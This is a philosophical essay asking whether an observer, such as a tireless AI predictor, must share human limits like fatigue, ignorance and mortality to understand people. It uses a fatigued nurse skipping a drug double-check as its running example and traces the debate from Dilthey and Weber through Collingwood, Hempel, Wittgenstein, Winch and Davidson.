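# Whether understanding people requires sharing their limitations

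## The argument, and what it means by limits, modelling and understanding

The shared-limits claim is that one must be subject to human limits in order to understand people. A limit is a bound on what an agent can do, know, remember, compute or withstand, so death, pain, ignorance and dependence on others all count. Philosophers have argued over versions of the claim in connection with history, anthropology and the mind of God, and more recently in connection with AI systems that predict human choices. The dispute is over whether an agent that forecasts human behaviour very well, but has none of the weaknesses that produce it, would understand people as well as model them. To model people is to have an internal structure from which one can work out what they will do.

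A nurse is eleven hours into a twelve-hour shift. Hospital policy requires a second nurse to check a drug before anyone gives it. An observer that never forgets, tires or dies has followed the ward for months, and it correctly predicts that this nurse will skip the check. What, if anything, has the observer failed to understand?

Studies of real wards have found the sort of regularities the observer would use. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, followed more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals and estimated that compliance with hand-washing rules fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. The US government's patient-safety summary of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), gives averages of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. Double-checking is a different task,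 but nurses describe something similar with it. Alshammari (2026), in *It's Not Just a System Error*, interviewed 14 nurses in two Saudi hospitals, who often said that fatigue wore down their adherence to safety checks. Still, the observer could not predict much from tiredness alone. *Association Between Missed Nursing Care and Nurse Fatigue* reports a correlation of only −0.12 between how well nurses recovered between shifts and how much care they missed, so recovery accounts for between one and two per cent of the variation in missed care. An observer that reliably predicts what an individual nurse will do must be tracking much more than tiredness.

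### The premises

Set out in steps, the case against the observer runs like this:

1. People's limits shape what they think and choose.
2. To understand those thoughts and choices, an observer has to grasp the limits from within.
3. Only a being under the limits can grasp them from within.
4. So a being without the limits can model people but cannot understand them.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning throughout the argument. Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. But "limits", "understand" and "from within" each have several meanings, and a reading that makes premise 2 plausible may make premise 3 false.

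As stated, this is the strong form of the claim, that understanding people requires being subject to their limits. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) holds it without reservation. It argues that AI systems cannot feel because they lack a central nervous system, and so can never truly appreciate what their actions do to the world. It adds that such systems could never truly understand the paper's own insights.

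The weak form of the argument is that sharing people's limits helps in understanding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a similar dispute in anthropology over whether a researcher must live inside a society to understand it, or whether immersion is useful but not strictly necessary. On the second view, the researcher must describe an activity as the participants would, using their idea of what counts as voting or praying, and immersion is one way to learn how.

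Testing the two forms also requires different evidence. One clear case of a being that lacks a limit but understands somebody who has it would refute the strong form. It would not refute the weak form, which is the claim that sharing a limit makes understanding easier or more accurate. Testing that claim requires comparing observers who have the limit with observers who lack it.

### Which limits

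Human limits fall roughly into four kinds. Bodily limits include pain, fatigue and death. Cognitive limits are bounds on memory, time and computation. One theory, resource rationality, holds that human thinking makes good use of these limited resources. Epistemic limits are ignorance and error. Social limits are dependence on other people and vulnerability to their possible actions and opinions.

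All four limits affect nurses on the ward, and fatigue is not the most conspicuous. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of the practice. Some of the obstacles they found are cognitive, such as multitasking and lack of time. Others are epistemic, since nurses judge the risk from what they know, and check less when the drug or the patient is familiar. Many are social. In a British survey of 48 nurses, 31 said that the lack of an available second nurse reduced checking. Junior nurses hesitate to challenge senior ones, and nurses who trust their colleagues check less.

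The same review shows how hard it can be to say what the nurse did. In an Australian hospital, researchers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required a double-check. Of these, 1.0% got an independent check, 92.5% got a "primed" one, in which the second nurse did not verify the dose independently, and 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. A record of signatures would not separate the independent checks from the primed ones. An observer needs some idea of what the nurses themselves count as checking before predicting that a nurse "will skip the check".

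An agent can be free of one kind of limit and fully subject to another. For example, a machine that never tires may still lack information about whether the pharmacy has verified a dose. The description "a being without human limits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which limits the being lacks.

### Why prediction is not enough

Most writers on the subject hold that prediction alone falls short of understanding, and their usual illustration comes from astronomy. Tycho Brahe kept meticulous records of the planets' positions and could forecast where Mars would soon be by interpolating between them. Johannes Kepler saw that the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and could derive the positions from that. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the two astronomers to argue that understanding requires predictions to come from a model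 that tracks real regularities in the thing predicted, rather than from luck or memorization. In Freeborn's view, Brahe had a little understanding, Kepler had more, and Newton, who derived the ellipse from a law of force, had more still.

Freeborn makes the idea precise by way of compression. Let D be a body of data, H a hypothesis about it, and L the length in bits of the shortest description of something. The hypothesis compresses the data if

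L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

that is, if stating the hypothesis and then whatever it leaves unexplained takes fewer bits than listing the data outright. A lookup table saves nothing, because it grows with every new entry. Compression is not sufficient either. A hypothesis can compress one sample by exploiting its accidents, and for understanding it has to capture regularities that persist in fresh data from the same source.

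On the ward, the contrast is between an observer that stores every past shift and looks up the nearest match, and one that models the separate effects of staffing, fatigue and trust in colleagues. The second observer can answer what-if questions, such as whether the nurse would have checked if a colleague had been free, or if the drug had been insulin. Many philosophers treat that ability as the mark of understanding why something happened.

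Freeborn's account does not require the observer to share anything with what it observes. By this standard, an observer with a good enough model of the nurse understands the nurse to some degree, so premise 2 is false. But Freeborn calls the account deliberately thin and does not offer it as the whole of understanding.

Researchers also differ on where to draw the line between prediction and understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues place Kepler on the side of prediction and Newton's mechanics on the side of understanding, and ask whether AI models have moved from one to the other. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that there are known ways to test whether an algorithm predicts well, but no such way to test whether it has understood.

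People, unlike planets, have a view of what they are doing. Their mental states have intentionality, the property of being about something. The nurse's belief that the pharmacy has verified the dose is about the dose even if the belief is false. A predictor can sometimes ignore these mental states. Otterski's *Mindreading* gives the example of a hand moving towards a cup. One observer expects the person to pick the cup up because the person wants a drink. Another expects the same thing because hands that move towards cups tend to end up holding them. Both observers are modelling the person, but only the first has represented anything in the person's mind.

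### Which understanding

An observer that represents people's beliefs and desires may still miss what they hope for when they want to be understood. Dan Zahavi, cited on this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, notes that in daily life we want to know what others feel, why they feel it and what it means to them. The philosopher Thomas Schramme remarks in Futurum Careers' *How does empathy help us to understand others* that for some people understanding means knowing why someone feels a certain way, while for others it takes a shared personal experience. The word "understanding" is therefore used in at least three senses.

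One is a grasp of reasons, which means seeing why an action made sense to the person who did it. In *Being Understood*, Dishaw (2024) describes Ava, who decides to leave her job of twenty years because the work is dull and she fears it makes no difference to the world. Her spouse Mia puts the decision down to a mid-life crisis. Mia's theory is good enough that she can say quite accurately what Ava would have done if she had been single, or after ten years in the job instead of twenty. She passes the what-if test but leaves out Ava's reasons. Dishaw calls these motivating reasons, the considerations that Ava herself sees as favouring the decision, and distinguishes them from explanatory reasons, which include any fact that helped to cause it. For the nurse, "it was the eleventh hour" is an explanatory reason, while "I give this drug every day and nobody was free" is a motivating one. Interviews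 with Dutch nurses in the review by Zhao and colleagues suggest that many skipped checks are conscious decisions made for reasons like the second.

Dishaw holds that to understand Ava, Mia must see such reasons as good ones, not just list them correctly. Mia can do this without agreeing with them, just as one can see a half-submerged stick as bent while knowing that it is straight.

Knowing what an experience is like is different again, because it means knowing how the experience feels to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding describes an imaginary psychologist who has mapped every connection among Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears. On one long-standing view, the psychologist would still not know what it was like to be Lincoln. Some philosophers add that certain concepts, such as chronic pain, are available only to people who have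 had the experience. A more moderate position is that others can acquire such a concept but will apply it unreliably, as a thirteen-year-old girl who has never been in love might do with the concept of love.

Finally, understanding can involve responding to a person as someone who matters. In another version of Dishaw's story, Ava explains herself and Mia answers "Noted." Mia believes every word, but Ava is as alone with her decision as before. Dishaw attributes this to Mia's failure to see the reasons for herself, and says being understood is valuable because it makes two people more present to each other. But someone can also have insight into a person without taking them seriously. A torturer may see a victim's reasons perfectly well and know what pain is like, yet treat neither as a reason to stop.

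The word "empathy" covers more than one of these kinds of understanding. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, while affective empathy is feeling something like what the other person feels, because that person feels it. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other. Cognitive empathy helps us grasp another person's reasons. Affective empathy seems closer to knowing what their experience is like, and it may prompt concern, though someone who catches a colleague's distress may just want to leave the room.

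### Undergoing a limit and representing it

Premise 3 refers to a being "under" the limits. An observer can relate to a limit in at least three ways. It can be under the limit now, it can have been under it in the past, or it can represent it, which means correctly modelling a limit that someone else is under without being under that limit itself.

Dishaw gives the example of the Wise Mentor, a senior academic advising a young scholar who is torn between work and a month with family. The mentor no longer thinks professional success is so important, but remembers when it seemed so, and through that memory can see the young scholar's reasons as the scholar sees them. If this counts as understanding, premise 3 is too strict in requiring people to share a limitation now, and a well-rested nurse who remembers being tired can understand a tired one. Simulation theory, the view that we understand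 others by running our own thinking or feeling from their starting point, would explain why the memory helps. The tireless observer has no such memory, so relaxing the premise to include past experience would not help it qualify.

Undergoing a limit also has a weakness as a source of understanding, because a person experiences only their own case. A. J. Ayer, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds, considered a telepath who comes to share another person's experience. The shared experience is then the telepath's own, and Ayer concluded that "telepathy is no better than the telephone". Likewise, a second exhausted nurse has only their own exhaustion to go on, and must still judge whether the colleague's is similar. Feeling confident about how the colleague feels does not settle the question. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that the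 feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

With these distinctions, the argument can come out differently for the same nurse. Suppose the nurse skipped the check believing that the pharmacy had verified the dose, when it had not. The limit is epistemic, and the observer wants to understand the nurse's reasons. Premise 3 looks false here. The observer has to represent what the nurse believed and see why, given that belief, moving on to the next patient made sense, but it does not have to share the nurse's ignorance. Sharing it would put the observer in a worse position, because it would not know there was a mistake to explain.

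Now suppose the nurse was simply exhausted, and the question is what the eleventh hour of the shift is like. If some concepts of feeling do require having had the feeling, an observer that has never been tired lacks a concept that no amount of compliance data can supply. The argument then succeeds, however good the forecast was.

Other pairings are harder to judge. Exhaustion makes walking down the corridor to find a colleague seem like too much effort for a routine check. The observer can quantify that effort, but on Dishaw's account it must also see the effort as a reason to skip the check, and it is not obvious that a reason can look good to a being it has never influenced. Fear of blame raises a similar problem. One of the nurses Alshammari interviewed said that reporting an error can make you look incompetent. An observer with no reputation to lose might predict exactly who will stay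 silent, but its accuracy would not show whether it could treat the fear as something that matters beyond its use in the prediction.

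## 1883 to 1948: understanding as re-living, and the first objections

The idea that an observer must grasp human life from within grew out of a nineteenth-century dispute about whether history could be a science. John Stuart Mill and others thought the study of people should look for causal laws, as physics does. The German historian Johann Gustav Droysen held that historical research tries to understand events rather than derive them from something else. *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding, came to mean grasping an action from the agent's point of view rather than explaining it by its causes.

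Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) turned this contrast into a theory, beginning with his *Introduction to the Human Sciences* of 1883, which covered both the humanities and the social sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he thought natural science owed its success to abstraction, using artificial constructions such as atoms and vibrations that capture only part of what we experience. In our own mental life, by contrast, he thought we experience the connections directly. Dilthey described being tired from overwork and worrying about the unfinished manuscripts in his files. He experienced the tiredness, the worry and the memory of the work as already connected, so he needed no hypothesis to join them.

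Dilthey's best-known formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* translates it, is that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". For him, explaining takes only the intellect, while understanding also draws on feeling and will. This implies that someone with intellect but no feeling or will could do physics but would make a poor historian. Dilthey still allowed causal explanation in the study of people. He thought scholars might find causal laws of economic growth, for example, though not of history as a whole.

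In an essay of 1900, Dilthey stressed that we meet other people only from the outside, through their words, gestures and deeds. We have to reconstruct their inner experiences, and how these connect, with material from our own lives. Dilthey thought people differ largely in how strongly they have various qualities, some of which are too faint to notice. An interpreter can therefore imagine some of their own tendencies as stronger and others as weaker, until the mixture resembles the other person's. This is re-living, and it seemed to require a common human nature because nobody can strengthen a tendency they lack altogether.

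For Dilthey, understanding a state of mind required the capacity for it, but not having been in it. He remarked that modern life left him little room for religious experience, yet he could re-live Luther's religious struggles by reading Luther's letters. In his last years he also placed much of what people share outside the individual mind. A child understands a square planted with trees, or a room with chairs arranged in it, because people share tendencies to set goals, create order and value things.

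On this theory, the tireless observer on the hospital ward could learn a good deal, including what a drug chart is for, if it too sets goals and puts things in order. But it could not re-live the eleventh hour of the nurse's shift, because it has not even a faint tiredness to strengthen. It would therefore fail to understand the nurse if understanding requires re-living, but the theorists of empathy disagreed about whether it does.

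### Three accounts of empathy

Theodor Lipps (1851–1914) took the word *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", from the study of art and applied it to our knowledge of other people. Lipps thought that when we see an angry face, we instinctively tend to imitate it, even if our own face does not move. This tendency stirs up something like anger in us. Because we are attending to the other person and do not notice the imitation, we see the anger as being in their face.

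Lipps argued against Mill's view that we know other minds by analogy. On Mill's account, I know that anger makes me scowl, I see you scowl, and I infer that you are angry. Lipps objected that this inference presupposes what it is meant to establish. If I know anger only as mine, I don't yet have the idea of someone else's anger. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lipps's account has a similar gap. Like Ayer's telepath, someone who imitates your anger only gains another experience of their own, and Lipps does not explain why this is more than projection.

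Of the three accounts, Lipps's makes it hardest for an observer to understand a person unlike itself. On his account, a being with no face or posture has nothing to imitate with, and one that never gets angry has no anger to find in others. Lipps even extended empathy to all mental activity that requires human effort. Read strictly, this means a being that adds without effort could not recognise that a child is struggling with a sum. That seems too strong, since the being could see the child's mistakes and crossings-out.

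Dullstein's *Einfühlung und Empathie* contrasts Lipps's inner re-enactment of feelings with the direct experience of others described by Edmund Husserl, Edith Stein and Max Scheler. Stein, Husserl's student, published her dissertation on empathy in 1917. In her example, a friend tells me that he has lost his brother, and I become aware of his grief without experiencing it as mine. Stein compares this with memory. When I remember an old joy, the remembering is happening now but the joy is not. In empathy, too, the act is mine and present, but the grief it reveals belongs to someone else. Empathy is therefore a kind of experience in its own right, and it does not have to reproduce the friend's grief in me.

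Stein also considered how well we can understand those who differ from us. We can grasp what a child feels in its hand even though our own hands are different, and we can even empathise with the pain in a dog's injured paw. But many of the dog's postures and movements mean little to us, and the further a body departs from the human type, the less of its experience we can fill in. Differences of character have a similar effect. An unbeliever can recognise that a religious person gives up everything for faith without being able to feel faith's pull. Likeness therefore affects how much an observer can grasp, which comes close to the weak form of the shared-limits claim.

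Scheler argued in 1913, and again in 1923, that sharing someone's feelings is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding them. In a panicking crowd, I may catch the panic without realising that it came from anyone else, and understand nobody better as a result. In Scheler's example, a cruel person grasps the victim's pain perfectly well, but enjoys it instead of sharing it. We can also see that a dog wagging its tail is happy, though we have no tail to imitate it with. For Scheler, we perceive joy in a laugh and shame in a blush, much as we perceive other things.

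If Scheler is right, an observer that has never been afraid could still recognise fear. But it would have to see people's expressions, which a record of drug checks does not contain. Scheler also thought that nobody could perceive another person's bodily sensations, so I may see that you are suffering without perceiving your particular ache. This exception matters here because pain and fatigue are two of the limits that the tireless observer lacks.

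### Weber and Simmel on Caesar

The best-known reply to the claim that we must be like people to understand them comes from Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*: "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar." Weber put the sentence in quotation marks, and the idea goes back to the sociologist Georg Simmel. Lichtblau recounts in *Das Verstehen des Verstehens* that Weber credited the 1905 edition of Simmel's book on the philosophy of history with pioneering work on the logic of understanding.

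Simmel held that we never grasp another person's full individuality, because that would require a sameness between knower and known that never quite exists. We have only fragments of the other person, and we complete them into a whole as the eye fills in its blind spot. Even our knowledge of ourselves is fragmentary. In the preface to *Die Probleme der Geschichtsphilosophie*, Simmel (1922) adds that the mind forms its picture of history through its own categories, so even a historian who resembled Caesar would have to construct him. This weakens the case against an observer unlike the people it tries to understand, since the gap that is supposed to disqualify it also exists, to a lesser degree, between any two people.

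Weber wrote that imagining oneself in the actor's place helps greatly in checking an interpretation but is not essential. He distinguished two ways an interpretation can be clear to us. We can follow it rationally, as we follow a calculation or a choice of means to an end, or emotionally, by sharing the feeling. Emotional understanding is easier the more prone we are to the feeling ourselves. But even when an emotion is stronger than anything we could feel, we can grasp something of its meaning and work out how it influenced the actor's choice of means.

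To analyse such a case, for example a stock exchange panic, Weber recommended first working out what purely rational investors would have done, then using fear to explain how the investors' actual behaviour differed. The rational course is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model, and Weber warned against mistaking it for a claim that people are mostly rational. In the terms used here, the analyst only has to represent the limit and does not need to have panicked.

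Weber also held that human limits such as fatigue, memory and mortality have no subjective meaning in themselves, so nobody can understand them in his sense. Both the actor and the sociologist must accept them as data. We can still understand how people act in light of them, as when someone writes a will because they know they will die. Dilthey, by contrast, treated tiredness as part of the experience to be understood. Weber's division suits a nurse who plans a break because she knows she will be tired. It works less well when tiredness has changed what seems worth doing, because the tiredness has then shaped her motive. Weber conceded that the understandable and non-understandable parts of a process are often mixed.

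Weber also conceded that someone with no susceptibility to mystical experience cannot fully understand it, and that the more another person's ultimate values differ from ours, the harder it is to enter into them. He therefore rejected the strong form of the shared-limits claim as a general rule but accepted much of the weak form.

### Collingwood's re-enactment

R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher who was also an archaeologist of Roman Britain, gave the most exact account of what a historian re-lives. It appears in *The Idea of History*, published in 1946, three years after his death. Every historical action, in Collingwood's view, has an outside and an inside. The outside of Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon is the movement of some men across a river. The inside is the thought behind it, which includes Caesar's defiance of the Republic's law. The historian has to get from one to the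 other, and Collingwood illustrates how with an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman law:

1. The historian reads the edict and works out what the words mean.
2. The historian reconstructs the situation that the emperor was trying to deal with, as the emperor saw it.
3. Treating that situation as if it were their own, the historian considers what could be done about it and the reasons for and against each option.
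4. The historian goes through the reasoning that led the emperor to this particular edict, and judges whether it was sound.

An obvious objection is that the historian and the emperor each have their own thoughts, so the historian can at best have a copy of the emperor's. Collingwood answers that if I think the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, I am thinking the very thought that Euclid had. We can separate a thought from the moment when someone had it, so another person can think it again.

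Sensations and feelings, by contrast, belong to the flow of experience and pass with it, according to Collingwood. We can still follow Epicurus's arguments, but nobody will ever know how the flowers smelled in his garden. Collingwood left bodily needs out of history for a related reason. He held that eating and sleeping are facts of nature, and that historians are interested only in the customs people have thought up around them. He even regarded birth and death, which give a biography its shape, as natural events outside the history of thought.

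The historian must therefore share the emperor's ability to reason, but need not be mortal or capable of suffering to re-enact the edict. The historian also need not share the emperor's ignorance, just as the observer on the ward did not have to share the nurse's mistaken belief about the pharmacy. A being without human weaknesses could in principle re-enact the edict, provided that it could think the same thoughts. In discussing medieval knights, Peter Winch raised the separate question of whether people in different cultures reason alike enough for the method to work.

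Collingwood gets this result by limiting understanding to thought. An observer could re-enact the nurse's thought that she gives this drug every day and that nobody is free to check it, but not her exhaustion. Collingwood would say that no historian could re-enact that either. The tireless observer is therefore at no disadvantage to anyone else, but this will not satisfy someone who wants to know what the shift was like. The restriction to thought also made the idea attractive to later philosophers of mind. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) traces the idea of understanding people by imagining their state of mind back to Collingwood's time, and dates its modern revival to papers by Jane Heal and Robert Gordon in 1986.

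### Hempel's and Abel's objections

Philosophers who wanted one scientific method for both nature and history thought all of this confused the way we arrive at an explanation with the explanation itself. Carl Hempel made the case in 1942 in "The Function of General Laws in History". As *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) describes it, Hempel held that every scientific explanation has the same structure. We derive the statement that an event occurred from general laws and particular facts, either with certainty or with some probability. One of his examples is the migration of farmers from the Dust Bowl to California. Drought and the prospect of a better life explain it only if we assume something like a law that people tend to move to regions with better living conditions.

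On this view, empathy is a source of hypotheses. A historian who imagines being a Dust Bowl farmer may think of the right law, but imagining this does not show that the law is true. Empathy is not sufficient for explanation, because a historian can identify completely with a figure and still get the motives wrong. Hempel argued that it is not necessary either. For example, a historian who cannot feel their way into the role of a paranoid figure may still explain some of that person's actions using the principles of abnormal psychology.

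The sociologist Theodore Abel broke this kind of understanding into steps in "The Operation Called *Verstehen*" (1948). In his example, the weather suddenly turns cold, and Abel sees his neighbour get up from his desk, chop some wood and light a fire. Abel concludes that the neighbour felt chilly and wanted to get warm. To reach this conclusion, he has to imagine how the drop in temperature would feel, treat the fire as a response to that feeling, and connect the two with a maxim from his own life, that people who feel cold look for warmth. The connection seems obvious because it is familiar, but its familiarity shows only that the explanation is possible. The neighbour may have lit the fire for some other reason, and finding out takes further evidence.

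Abel thought the same was true of social statistics. If fewer people in a farming community marry after the crops fail, we readily suppose that people who have lost income fear new commitments. We base this on our own experience of worry, and it may be right, but only objective tests can show how probable it is. *Verstehen* therefore supplies hunches and makes unfamiliar behaviour less puzzling, but it does not add to our knowledge or verify anything.

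These objections are effective against the strong form of the shared-limits claim when it is applied to causal explanation. An observer that had never been cold could learn from records that people light fires when the temperature drops, and its evidence might be better than Abel's. Weber had already accepted the point about verification. He wrote that an interpretation, however clear it seems, remains a plausible hypothesis until there is evidence that it gives the actual cause.

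But Hempel and Abel assumed that explanation, in their sense, is the only aim. Droysen had denied this long before. Suppose Hempel's paranoid figure is a ruler who has his closest allies killed. From abnormal psychology, we might expect someone in his condition to turn on his friends. That explanation could be complete without showing what he believed they were plotting, or why killing them seemed to him the only safe course. Someone who wants to grasp his reasons would still have to find these things out.

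William Dray, who followed Collingwood, developed this reply in 1957. He argued that when we explain an action by the agent's reasons, we appeal to a principle about what it makes sense to do in the situation, rather than a generalisation about what people usually do. Hempel answered that such a principle shows at most why the person should have acted that way, not why they did. Hempel seems right. Abel's neighbour could have an excellent reason to light a fire but light it because guests were coming. A historian who wants to know a person's actual reasons needs evidence as much as one who wants causes. Dray's reply also doesn't show that the historian must share the agent's weaknesses. To see why the ruler thought the killings would make him safe, a historian has to work out what the ruler believed and feared, but doesn't need to have ever been paranoid.

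## 1953 to 1989: what an interpreter must have in common with the person interpreted

Hempel and Dray disagreed about how to explain what a ruler did, but both assumed that a historian could make sense of the ruler's words and actions. From the 1950s, philosophers asked what makes this possible, and how much an interpreter must share with other people to interpret them.

### Wittgenstein's lion

The most famous remark on the subject is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953: "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Many readers have taken this as a claim about lions. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes one who objects that lions already communicate, and that Wittgenstein might have noticed this if he had watched some animals.

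Philosophers have read Wittgenstein's remark about the lion in other ways, several of which Schroeder (2018) discusses in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker took Wittgenstein to mean that a lion's life is too unlike ours for its noises to count as speech. Hanjo Glock thought he meant that we could never learn a language of growls and roars. Schroeder objects that Wittgenstein would not have called such noises a language if we could not learn to understand them.

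Schroeder looks instead at the remarks around the one about the lion in Wittgenstein's manuscripts. In the next remark, Wittgenstein writes that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. On this reading, Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on in their mind. When a male lion takes over a pride, he may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. If he announced this beforehand, we would know what he was thinking, but we would find him just as strange.

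Wittgenstein also wrote that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Schroeder explains this with the example of someone who suggests a game of chess and has a particular regional version in mind. Nobody can run through all the rules in the three seconds it takes to make the suggestion, so a mind-reader would find a few words and perhaps an image, but not the rules. The speaker knows which version they meant because they could explain it if asked. By the same reasoning, an observer that could read the nurse's every thought might still not know what the nurse meant by "checked".

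Other people can be as puzzling as lions. Wittgenstein describes going to a country with strange traditions, mastering the language, and still being unable to "find our feet" with the people. In a 1948 note, his example was how Englishwomen seem to other Europeans. He also asked whether we might learn to predict someone's reactions and still be unable to understand him. Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch about a bed salesman, Mr Lambert, who puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". He takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". We can predict what Mr Lambert will do, but his behaviour makes no sense to us.

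Mr Lambert lacks a reason. But Schroeder thinks that understanding people, in its most demanding sense, also requires tastes and attitudes similar enough to theirs that we can imagine doing the same. Someone who finds my jokes childish may know exactly what I am trying to do and still be unable to join in.

None of this shows that an interpreter must share people's limits. Lions get hungry and tired, feel pain and die, and so did the Englishwomen of the 1940s. If Wittgenstein still found them enigmatic, sharing these limits is not enough for understanding, though it might be necessary. The affinity Schroeder describes concerns what people find funny, outrageous or exciting, and an observer could share some of those attitudes without sharing the limits.

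### Winch on birth, death and sexual relations

Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, tried to explain how an outsider can begin to understand an unfamiliar people. His essay "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964) is largely about the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard had studied. The Azande held that sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers. This seems to imply that if one man is a witch, all the men in his clan are too, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion. Lukes recounts in *Different cultures, different rationalities?* (2000) that Winch thought a European who presses them to this contradiction has misunderstood them, because they were not using witchcraft as a scientific theory. Their magical rites might express an acceptance that life is subject to chance, rather than a failed attempt to control it.

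If standards of what makes sense can differ this much, a stranger to a society needs somewhere to start. Winch proposed three "limiting notions": birth, death and sexual relations. The customs around them vary widely, but every known society gives them a central place. A stranger who cannot see the point of an institution can ask how it bears on one of the three. Winch credited the idea to Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century Italian philosopher, who observed that all nations have a religion, solemnise marriages and bury their dead.

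Winch showed how this might work in a reply to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. According to an early ethnography, some Australian Aboriginal people carried a stick or stone that they treated as their soul. A man who lost his would anoint himself as his people anointed the dead. MacIntyre could state the rules for this practice but could not make sense of it. Winch asked him to imagine a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair, loses it, and asks her to forgive him. Husbands and wives can feel something similar about a lost wedding ring. Winch thought the Aboriginal man was expressing concern for his life as a whole, and that the anointing connected this concern with his death.

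Winch thought that birth and death are part of what gives human actions their meaning. Weber had counted mortality among the bare facts that a sociologist must accept as data, and Collingwood had placed birth and death outside the history of thought. I can watch an animal die and carry on living, but my own death will end my capacity to do good or evil, and Winch thought my idea of that capacity depends on my life having an end.

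Winch did not consider an interpreter that was never born and will never die. Such a being could still use his three notions to decide where to look, because it would only need to know that people are born, have sexual relations and die. It would have more trouble with his method of comparison, which explains a strange practice through a familiar one. It could notice that the stick resembles the wedding ring, but it has never had a ring to lose, so both practices would be strange to it.

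If this being could lose a companion for ever, it would know what it is for something irreplaceable to be gone, and the comparison could start from there. If nothing that happened to it was ever final, it would have no such starting point. Winch's argument would then give the shared-limits claim some support, but it would show only that one route to understanding was closed.

Interpreters may also have other ways to understand people. Winch points out that every society marks birth, death and sexual relations, but this does not show that they are a better starting point than, say, food or quarrels over property. Lukes argues that people in every culture have to understand, predict and control their surroundings, and that an interpreter can recognise them as trying to understand the world correctly. An immortal being with anything to find out would have at least that in common with us.

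### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language looked for the common ground in what people believe. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter", who must work out what people are saying without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of their beliefs. The difficulty is that what someone says depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution runs roughly like this:

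1. The interpreter notes which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Kurt, for example, tends to accept "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and not otherwise.
2. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about such things, and mostly consistent.
3. The interpreter infers that "Es regnet", when Kurt says it, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at the time.
4. The interpreter looks for a set of words and rules that yields a statement of this kind for every sentence in the language. Where it makes better sense of the whole, the interpreter concedes that Kurt has made a mistake.

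Davidson borrowed the form of step 3 from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes that this is a surprising basis for a theory of meaning, because "snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true but mean different things. So the interpreter has to fit the whole language at once rather than match sentences to facts one at a time.

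The assumption in step 2 is the principle of charity. The name comes from a 1959 paper by N. L. Wilson, whose example Siantonas (2023) describes. Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boudica. Nobody fits all five, but Julius Caesar fits four, so Wilson concludes that Charles is talking about him. Davidson extended the idea from names to everything a person says and thinks. He regarded charity as necessary for interpretation rather than as a kindness, because if most of Kurt's beliefs seemed false to us, we would have no grounds for saying what they were about.

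Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that charity can lead an interpreter to count people as right when they would naturally be wrong. In his example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view has a martini glass, but it contains water and he is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher.

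An interpreter who tries to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible will take him to mean the man in the garden. Most of us would say Paul means the man in front of him and is mistaken about that man. Grandy's principle of humanity gives this reading. As Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy* explains the principle, we should attribute to other people the beliefs and desires we suppose we would have in their circumstances.

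This rule lets interpreters use their own limits to understand other people. I cannot see through walls, or tell water from gin across a room. When I imagine walking into the party, I make Paul's mistake myself, so I don't need a theory of human eyesight to know that he would make it. Suppose instead that the interpreter can see the whole house and garden and detect what is in every glass. If it asks what it would mean by Paul's words, it will think of the man in the garden and misunderstand Paul. To understand him, it also has to work out what he can see from where he is standing. This requires it to represent Paul's limits correctly, but not to share them. The example therefore supports the weak form of the shared-limits claim but not the strong form.

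Davidson's version of charity may already handle the case. *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* (2008) argues that Grandy's criticism works against the principle as W. V. Quine stated it, but not against the one Davidson developed. In Lander University's summary of this later version, the interpreter takes speakers to be responding to the same features of the world as we would in similar circumstances. Paul is responding to the man in front of him, so he means that man. Quine himself came close to Grandy's idea when discussing reports of belief. In a passage that Davies quotes, he says that we report someone's beliefs by projecting ourselves into the state of mind we imagine they were in, and then saying what would be natural for us.

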